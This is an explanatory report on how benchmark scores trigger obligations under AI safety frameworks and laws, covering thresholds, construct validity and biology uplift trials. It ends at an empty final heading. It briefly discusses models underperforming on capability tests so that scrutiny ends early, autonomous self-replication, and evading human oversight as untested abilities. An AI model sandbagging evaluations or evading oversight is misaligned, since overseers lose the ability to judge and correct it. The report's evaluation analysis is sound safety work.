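# Benchmark scores as triggers for AI regulation and safety-framework decisions

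## How a test score comes to trigger an obligation

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as guiding someone through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Many of these companies publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which abilities call for which safeguards, and some laws now require one. The safeguards take money and time. A developer may have to tighten security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), restrict who may use the model, or stop training it. Whether the developer must take these steps depends largely on the model's test scores.

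A *score trigger* is a rule that starts or lifts an obligation when a test result reaches or passes a stated level. Suppose a company promises extra protections for any model that answers 80 percent of a set of virology questions correctly. The 80 percent is the *cut score*, the value at which the result changes the decision. The score matters because of the fear that such a model could help a novice make a weapon. Testers cannot observe that ability directly, because the obvious test would require novices to make weapons. The ability is an example of a *construct*, a broad property that a test should measure but that testers cannot observe directly.

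A *capability threshold* describes, usually in words, an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one for biology and chemistry that includes no test or number. A model crosses it by giving people with a basic technical background enough "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what those people would get from the tools available in 2021.

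Testers can also use a score to show that a model is below a capability threshold. This is called a *rule-out*, and it relies on the model failing tasks that anything above the threshold should manage. For example, any model able to break into a hardened bank network should manage a student's hacking exercise. If a model fails the exercise after a serious attempt to get its best work, testers can conclude that it could not break into the bank network. A model that passes may still be far from able to do so, and the pass means only that testers can't use this exercise to show that the model is below the threshold.

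On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had done well enough on preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the higher of its two cybersecurity thresholds. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model met the threshold. Astra had by then been under heavy obligations for 25 days because OpenAI could not rule out the threshold.

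### From test items to an obligation

There are four steps between the questions on a test and an obligation: from the questions to a score, from the score to a capability, from the capability to a risk, and from the risk to the obligation. OpenAI's biology tests illustrate these steps.

The items are the individual questions and tasks. OpenAI uses items that domain experts developed to cover five stages of creating a biological threat (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release). Some are about troubleshooting laboratory processes. Counting successes gives a score, but the same model can score quite differently depending on *elicitation*, the work of getting it to show its full ability. OpenAI's policy is to test the model at its highest settings, in a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and with the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model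 use tools and carry out a task in many steps). It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to improve a model's performance.

Treating the score as a sign of the capability requires a separate argument. A model might correctly explain why a cell culture died but still be of little use to a beginner who cannot tell that the culture is dead. OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies and provides for "deep dives" to check them. These can include probing by human experts and laboratory studies by outside parties.

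A *threat model* links a capability to a risk by describing who would use the capability, how, and with what result. The threat model behind OpenAI's biology threshold is that non-state groups would carry out more attacks with known agents. Whether they would depends on facts that no test of the model can reveal, such as how many people want to carry out attacks and how easily they can get materials. It also depends on the baseline used for comparison. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sets out two options. Developers can measure risk against a fixed point in the past, as OpenAI does with its baseline of 2021 tools, or against whatever is already on the market. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it may constrain a careful developer while its rivals continue.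 A moving baseline can allow what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each release adds only a little risk to the one before but the total keeps rising.

A company rarely has to shelve a model because it crosses a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes two successive thresholds. The first identifies an ability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, and the second is used to decide whether the model, with safeguards added, is safe enough to train further or release. A company can therefore make a model generally available even if it exceeds the company's highest capability threshold. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI released Terra to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users with the protections it had built for Astra.

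The safeguards can still be a burden. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. After the 7 August finding, the company extended that monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

An error at any of these steps carries through to the end, and a precise score cannot correct a poor threat model. Most companies deal with the uncertainty by describing the middle steps in words rather than numbers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes Microsoft's explanation that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility while the understanding of risk is still at an early stage. Two of the twelve, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks instead. At the other companies, someone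 has to judge whether the scores show that a model has the ability the policy describes.

### How three companies decide

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the developer tests its own models and judges the results against thresholds that it wrote itself.

OpenAI tracks three categories of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. The company bases these on severe harm, by which it means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It also tracks a category only if it can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and acquires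 resources to keep running, is instead on a separate list for further research, partly because OpenAI considers its threat models too immature. Even a dangerous ability is therefore less likely to trigger anything if nobody can measure it well yet.

The decision begins with automated tests of every covered model. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for these tests in advance, which are cut scores in the sense used here. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of leaders from across the company. The group weighs the scores with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. It can find that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive. It then assesses whether the planned safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee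 of the board oversees these decisions.

If a model stays below the cut scores in this procedure, the group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action. A higher score indicates only that the model may have reached the threshold, and the group still has to judge whether it has. This makes some sense, because it reserves scarce expert time for the doubtful cases. But if a model underperforms on a test, for whatever reason, the inquiry can end early unless the group chooses to look further.

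A High finding requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. A Critical finding requires safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and the framework calls for the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

When OpenAI published these rules in April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update them before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, the company announced that it would "evolve" the framework but gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite in progress. OpenAI then designated Astra as Critical under the April 2025 rules. In late October, Help Net Security still cited that version as the source of the Critical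 definition. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI gave the same rating to a specialised hacking model on 5 November.

OpenAI published two more documents that month. *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out protections for research, internal use and public release, and *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a starting point for safety standards that developers would share. OpenAI appears not to have released a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026.

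Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, which the company replaced with a rewrite in February 2026, paired each Capability Threshold with a set of Required Safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and deploy such a weapon, and the higher one if it could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

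For example, to judge whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet had crossed one of these thresholds, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. The threshold's wording does not specify how to combine these three different kinds of evidence. If a model was judged to have crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to apply the matching safeguards, and the policy also set conditions for halting deployment or development.

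Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.0, the edition quoted in the same comparison, identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. In theory, this works well for ruling out risks, because a model that lacks even one of those capabilities can't cause severe harm by that path. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Like Anthropic's policy, the framework calls for mitigations and sets conditions for halting deployment or development.

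Google DeepMind's first CBRN level is harder to connect to a test than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A model reaches it by giving actors with low to medium resources enough uplift (improvement over what they could do otherwise) to produce additional *expected harm* at severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many such actors there are and how likely they are to try to cause harm. The threshold therefore covers risk as well as capability, so no score on a biology test could by itself establish that a model had crossed it.

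### Four kinds of trigger

Developers and lawmakers could attach obligations to other things than capability. In an earlier brief, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum discusses four kinds of threshold:

- A compute threshold depends on the computing resources that went into training the model.
- A capability threshold depends on what the model can do, for example whether it gives clear instructions for synthesising a lethal and transmissible pathogen.
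- A risk threshold depends on the estimated likelihood and size of the harm, much as aviation regulators limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour.
- An outcome threshold depends on whether the model could uniquely enable one of a list of scenarios that lead to an intolerable result.

The closer a trigger is to the harm, the harder it is to measure. Anyone with the training records can count computing operations, but the count is only loosely related to danger. A risk estimate addresses the danger directly, but AI developers have almost nothing comparable to the long accident records that aviation regulators use. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum considers them an effective compromise. The Forum isn't neutral, since its members wrote many of those frameworks, but its reasoning seems right as far as it goes.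 Score triggers matter mostly for capability and outcome thresholds, because model tests can inform those.

### From company policy to law

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September, and OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it called a "living document".

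The idea appealed because of its "if-then" form. Nobody in 2023 could show that a model was able to help a novice build a weapon, and companies were unlikely to accept expensive restrictions based on a forecast. But they could agree in advance on what they would do if the ability appeared. The Frontier Model Forum adds two practical arguments for setting thresholds early. Some safeguards take a long time to build, and a company without a threshold when results arrive will tend to decide ad hoc, with no fixed reference point for weighing benefits against risks. Both arguments favour thresholds that are as definite as possible, which gives some support to numerical thresholds over verbal ones.

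At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk and to comply with it. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers defined in terms of capabilities. Before these rules, a company that ignored its own threshold had done little more than break a promise. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with both, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Neither the California law nor the EU code sets a cut score. The developer still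 chooses the tests and words the threshold, but in California it is now legally bound by the framework it publishes.

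## What must hold for a score to show a danger

A published framework binds a developer to a threshold, but someone must still decide whether test results show that a model has crossed it. Whether they do depends on *construct validity*, the degree to which evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the property the test is meant to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, notes that companies and governments partly rely on such tests for major decisions about releasing models, and that the tests' validity can be difficult to judge.

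A test can fail by leaving out part of the ability it is meant to measure. A written exam on growing viruses, for example, tests the knowledge involved but not the practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance through a whole laboratory process. A model could therefore pass the exam, and trigger expensive safeguards, without being much help in the laboratory.

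Test designers can narrow this gap by testing more of the process. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps), recommends tasks that match the individual steps on a path to harm, so that testers can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. That chance may be much lower than its score on each step. A model that completes each of five steps 80 percent of the time would complete all five only about a third of the time, if it gets one try at each and the steps succeed or fail independently.

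A test can also fail because its score reflects something other than what it is meant to measure. If the right answers in a multiple-choice test on pathogens tend to be the longest, a model could do well by picking long answers. The biosecurity review recommends checking that performance does not drop sharply once testers control for such shortcuts, and adds that a model may have seen similar questions in training. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a similar problem in tests of agents, citing an evaluation of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of a set of airline-booking tasks.

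### Telling cyber ability from general ability

Researchers can look for these failures by comparing tests with one another. A test has *convergent validity* if its scores correlate strongly with scores on other tests of the same construct. It has *discriminant validity* if its scores correlate less strongly with scores on tests of different constructs.

Suppose researchers give 50 models two cybersecurity tests and also average each model's scores in subjects such as mathematics, history and law into a general index. The table below gives invented correlations between each pair of results. A correlation of 1 means that two results rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

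| | Cyber test A | Cyber test B | General index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber test A | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Cyber test B | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| General index | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

General ability alone can explain the 0.81 correlation between the cyber tests, so it is not good convergent evidence of a separate cyber ability. Both tests correlate at 0.90 with the general index. If they shared nothing except general ability, their expected correlation would be the product of those two correlations, 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. If the cyber tests had instead correlated at 0.95, the correlation remaining after removing the general index would be (0.95 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.74, which would be decent evidence that they share something more specific.

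A rising score on the cyber tests in the table would be a fair warning even if the tests measured only general ability, because a model that is better at everything is probably better at hacking too. But such tests would mislead if a developer had trained a mediocre model intensively on hacking, or had removed the hacking knowledge from a very able one.

Correlation with general ability is not enough to establish what a benchmark measures. WMDP is a public set of questions about knowledge that could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that the hazardous knowledge it tests rises closely with general ability. Yet researchers have also lowered models' WMDP scores through "unlearning", a way of removing particular knowledge from a trained model, while largely preserving their general abilities. The questions must therefore measure something besides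 general ability. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a lower score does not demonstrate that the dangerous ability has gone.

### Correlations among real benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on a large scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure. Four of the concepts were capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven concerned safety, such as bias and refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were uninformative or unreliable, then calculated how closely each pair of the remaining benchmarks agreed in ranking the models. They also tested whether one underlying ability could predict a model's individual answers on two benchmarks as well as two separate abilities could.

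The capability benchmarks looked much like the invented table. Rankings on reasoning tests often agreed with rankings on knowledge tests as closely as rankings on tests of the same concept agreed with each other, and assuming a single ability predicted the answers about as well as assuming two. Safety benchmarks with the same label, by contrast, often agreed only weakly, and some pairs had zero or negative correlation. A label such as "bias" or "refusal" may cover several distinct things, and Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these benchmarks are badly made.

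They found that using the same scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as targeting the same concept. Two tests may therefore agree partly because an AI model grades the answers on both, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation. Some benchmarks also appeared to measure the wrong concept. One question in BBQ, a widely used bias test, describes a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage gives no way to tell. A biased model might name the man, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Rankings by BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

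In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything that other benchmarks don't. He worked mainly with the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. Four of the benchmarks were economic. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could produce the correlations, and found no separate economic dimension.

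He also tried to predict each economic score from the other eleven benchmarks. Three dimensions predicted it slightly better than one, at least with the linear methods that worked best, and the same was true for the other eight benchmarks. The scores therefore contain information that a single general index misses and that the factor analysis alone would not have revealed, though none of it is specifically economic.

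Some of what looks like general ability may reflect when a model was released. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main dimension, because newer models do better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, raises a similar problem with model size, since the "capabilities" that standard factor analysis extracts are often stand-ins for it. He proposes a statistical model that separates size, capability and measurement error. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats rising success on apprentice-level hacking tasks and the growing length of software tasks that models can complete as measures of different constructs, and rightly does not combine them into a single trend in risk.

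Desai and colleagues did not test the concepts of biological or cyber danger, and Zhu did not study dangerous-capability tests. Their results are a reason to check those tests but can't replace that check. A developer could start cheaply by running its cyber test on some of the models in Desai and colleagues' published dataset. If the test ranked the models in the same order as the reasoning benchmarks, the developer would need other evidence before treating a high score as a specific sign of hacking ability.

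### What benchmark authors leave out

Few benchmark authors offer much evidence that their scores mean what they claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers to 2,189, a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 for full review. For each article, the reviewers answered the same questions about how it defined what it was measuring, how it chose and scored the tasks, and what it claimed. Two reviewers independently read a sample of 46 articles and agreed only moderately (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

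About 78 percent of the articles defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 percent of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Omitting the margin of error matters when a score triggers an obligation. Suppose the cut score is 80 percent and a model answers 78 of 100 questions correctly. If those questions are a random sample of all that testers could have asked, the 95 percent margin of error is about plus or minus eight points. The model's true score may well be above the cut, but a report that gives only the 78 makes it look clearly below.

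Bean and colleagues studied conference papers, so their review does not cover tests that developers build and keep private. Those tests may be better, since the companies can afford laboratory studies and expert graders, but they may also be worse, and outsiders often can't tell which.

### Risks that public benchmarks do not cover

Even a valid test cannot show a danger it was not designed to detect. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the EU code of practice, which lists thirteen capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that can contribute to the most serious risks. They gathered 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, and experts labelled a sample of 597 with the capabilities and tendencies each question tested. The researchers then compared three language models' labels with the experts' and used the model that agreed best to label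 the whole set.

Most of the questions tested for false statements, bias or unreliable performance. Only 31 concerned offensive cyber ability, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 concerned autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research, which are the abilities that matter most in scenarios where people lose control of an AI system.

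The choice of benchmarks explains part of this result. Two of the six, a general-knowledge exam called MMLU and the bias test BBQ, supplied 89 percent of the questions, and neither tests dangerous capability. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, although coding is relevant to AI research. They also left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test in their own list of benchmarks used by OpenAI and Anthropic. Caban later described the finding as zero coverage across the "entire public benchmark corpus", which is too strong for a study of six benchmarks.

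Developers do test for these risks in other ways. OpenAI has its own expert-written biology tests, Anthropic has measured how much its models help novices, and Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission specialised outside evaluations, often confidentially. But Prandi and colleagues do show that a company could not demonstrate compliance with the EU code by pointing to popular public benchmarks. Confidential testing can fill the gap for the developer, but everyone else has to rely on the developer's account of the results. They advise regulators to ask for a "portfolio of evidence" that includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) and monitoring of models in use.

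### Can benchmarks support regulation at all?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, think that better coverage would not solve the problem. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety tests before release are useful to a regulator only if results on tested cases support conclusions about untested ones.
2. Drawing those conclusions requires a causal theory. Newton's laws explain why a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds.
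3. No such theory exists for deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. The models learn billions of numerical weights, and nobody knows which features of an input determine the output.
4. Without a theory, regulators cannot choose a representative set of test cases, however large they make it.
5. So benchmarks cannot give regulators the assurance of safety that crash tests and drug trials provide.

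They give the example of a toy chatbot that must refuse children's dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test contained a certain word, and no safe request did, the chatbot could pass by refusing any request with that word. It would then fail when a child made a dangerous request without it.

Requiring a causal theory is too strict. Drug trials can show that a treatment works before anyone understands how, provided that future patients resemble the people in the trial. Stanovsky and colleagues accept that regulated drugs have unexplained side effects, but reply that regulators at least have a theory to correct when something goes wrong. I think their case is stronger if it rests instead on whether testing resembles real use. People use AI models in ways that no tester anticipated, some users search for failures, and developers may keep adjusting a model until it passes a particular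 benchmark.

Showing that a model is safe also differs from showing that it has an ability. Stanovsky and colleagues are concerned with malfunctions, so they need to know that a model will behave well in every untested case. A capability threshold depends on whether a model can do something, and success can be enough to show that it can. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a hardened network without help, testers don't need a theory of deep learning to conclude that it can break into such networks at least some of the time.

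Failure is harder to interpret, and the argument does apply here. Ruling out a danger because a model failed an easy task assumes that the model could not do a harder one. Crash tests rely on similar reasoning, but the assumption is less secure for AI models than for cars. Kearns cites several studies in which trivial changes, such as rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, greatly altered models' scores. A model might therefore fail the easy task for some incidental reason and still manage the dangerous one.

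Stanovsky and colleagues propose regulating uses instead of models. They would require a human to oversee and answer for every AI decision where a malfunction would be too serious, and would require warnings on lower-risk products. This is sensible for medical devices or border control, but it does little about someone who wants help making a weapon, because the human overseeing the model is then the source of the danger.

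### Using a weak test as a screen

A test too weak to show whether a model is dangerous may still be good enough for choosing which models need a closer look. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's two-stage policy. The preliminary evaluations measure accuracy on public biology benchmarks, including WMDP's biology questions. The in-depth evaluations compare the model with experts and, more ambitiously, measure how people perform in safe laboratory experiments with and without the model's help.

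Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a quick test flags all 5 along with 40 harmless ones. Only one in nine flagged models is dangerous, so the test would be a very poor basis for restricting them. But evaluators could still use it to skip an expensive investigation of the other 55 models without missing a dangerous one. For this kind of screening, it hardly matters if the test mostly measures general ability, as long as the dangerous models are also generally capable.

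This is a good answer to the claim that benchmarks have no place in regulation, but it depends on the screen missing very few dangerous models. A narrow model trained mainly on biological data might do poorly on a test that tracks general ability and never reach the second stage. The developer can discover such misses only by also running the in-depth tests on some models that score low. OpenAI's procedure allows for this but does not require it.

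## What biology tests show about uplift

The most ambitious biology evaluations compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. The aim is to measure *uplift*, or how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with their existing resources. Most companies word their biological thresholds in terms of uplift, so determining whether a model has crossed one requires evidence about people as well as the model.

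An uplift claim has to specify a group of people, a task and a baseline. If a share p₀ of the group completes the task with the baseline resources, and a share p₁ completes it with the model added, the uplift is either the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁/p₀. These can give very different impressions. A model that raises novices' chance of success from 2 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000 triples it but adds only 4 successes per 1,000 attempts. A rise from 40 to 60 percent adds 200 successes per 1,000 attempts, though it is only a 1.5-fold increase.

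Company thresholds don't specify how much uplift is too much. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) collects the wording of six developers' thresholds and acknowledges that terms such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave that judgment to the developer. The companies are more specific about whose uplift they consider and what baseline they use. At the time, Anthropic's lower CBRN threshold compared what novices could do with the model to what they could do with 2023 online resources, assuming they had funding and up to a year. The choice of group matters because clear explanations of standard techniques might help an undergraduate a great deal and tell a virologist nothing new, while help with designing proteins might be useful only to the virologist.

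A score on a question-and-answer test does not itself measure uplift, because the model takes the test alone. A model could correctly answer 90 percent of a set of virology questions and still give novices no uplift if a search engine would have given them the same answers. A developer needs separate evidence of what people do with the answers and how well they would have done without them.

### From written questions to the laboratory

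Of the biology tests, knowledge questions are the furthest from measuring uplift. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote a multiple-choice set focused on *tacit knowledge*, which people usually pick up by doing the work or from colleagues. OpenAI has never published the set, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But the questions don't test anything that happens after someone learns the answer, and the multiple-choice format includes the right answer among the options the model sees.

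Troubleshooting questions, which require the model to work out why an experiment failed, come a little closer. The best known are in the Virology Capabilities Test, where the model must pick out all the correct statements from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that the leading model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on this test, even in the experts' own specialities. For a similar test, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write three questions about each of 52 laboratory procedures they had used.

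These tests leave out the work of formulating the question, because an expert has already noticed the failure, chosen the relevant details and described them in the right vocabulary. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer.

Written planning trials compare the plans people write with and without a model's help. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Such trials don't test whether people can carry out their plans, and a plan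 that satisfies a grader may fail in practice. The groups were also small, with 8 to 10 people each. In a group of ten, one person who scores 50 points higher than expected raises the average by 5 points.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length and judge how useful its help would be to an attacker. They can follow up on weak answers and explore problems that no test writer thought of. There is usually no comparison group. Specialists also know what to ask and which answers to ignore, so red-teaming is better evidence about uplift to experts than to novices. The results depend heavily on which specialists the developer hires.

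Physical laboratory trials come closest to measuring real uplift, because participants have to make the experiment work themselves. These trials use harmless materials and tend to leave out obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as obtaining supplies and setting up a laboratory without attracting attention.

### Novices using models on screen

Zhang and colleagues gave biology novices tasks from eight benchmarks and compared those who could use leading models with those who had only the internet. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, switching between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer coding and problem-solving tasks, generally one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

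Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, which were about 5 to 95 without models and 17 to 83 with them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them. Experts who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no model scored 22.2 percent.

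This is substantial uplift, at least on tests, but models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 percent and novices with models scored 25.3 percent. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5 and 42.2 percent. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with models scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent. Some participants had found questions from that exam online, which may explain part of their lead. Either way, a model's own score was an unreliable guide to what a novice could achieve with it.

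On one long virology task, models gave novices no measurable uplift. Novices scored 58.2 percent without them and 53.4 percent with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed a model's help to find it. If so, a single good document may have been enough to remove the models' advantage, which shows how much uplift depends on the baseline. They also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions, which makes the result less reliable.

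### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether models help novices in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

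Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory that mixed useful supplies with irrelevant ones. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used models. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its main outcome, completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

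Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks. The table gives the number of people who succeeded at each task, calculated where necessary from the published percentages and ratios.

| Task | With models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 | 42 |
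| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 | 14 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 14 | 9 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 |

So few people finished that two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead of the internet-only group. In planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates equivalent to about 14 people finishing with the internet alone and 31 with models. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted rates equivalent to about 9 and 21. The tasks were much harder than expected, and the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

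The individual tasks look more favourable to the models, since the model group had more successes on four of the five. The difference was clearest in growing cells, but even there, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the models' favour about 6 percent of the time. The model group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of them. Models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, even if few finished.

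Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis. They pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model that treats the effects on different tasks as related, so that tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 of 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, the best estimate is that about 28 would succeed with AI models, with an interval from 15 to 52. For completing all three core tasks, the estimate was about 1.3, with a similarly wide interval.

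This isn't evidence that the models were safe, because the interval reaches 2.62, which means they could more than double a novice's chances. No company has said whether that would count as "significant". Participants also had only eight weeks, much less than the year that Anthropic's threshold allowed, and a determined attacker might work harder than a student paid by the hour. In other ways, success was easier for participants than it would be for an attacker, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to link the tasks into one continuous process. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

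The novices' results also fell short of what the models' benchmark scores had suggested. Hong and colleagues chose these models for their high scores on biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, but only 4 of the 77 novices given a model finished, far fewer than would be expected if the models let novices perform like virologists. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and supplies to use, which may be why they helped so little with assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Video may be better than text for a skill such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

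Participants may just have been bad at using the models. They had four hours of training, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone, which also suggests that novices were missing some of the available help. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so heavier use might not have fixed the problem.

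The trial's largest limitation now is the age of its models. OpenAI released GPT-5 partway through the trial, and several generations of more capable models have come out since. People have also had more practice using AI models. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have been published, so the best evidence on physical uplift comes from models that no developer would now consider advanced.

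### How test results became decisions

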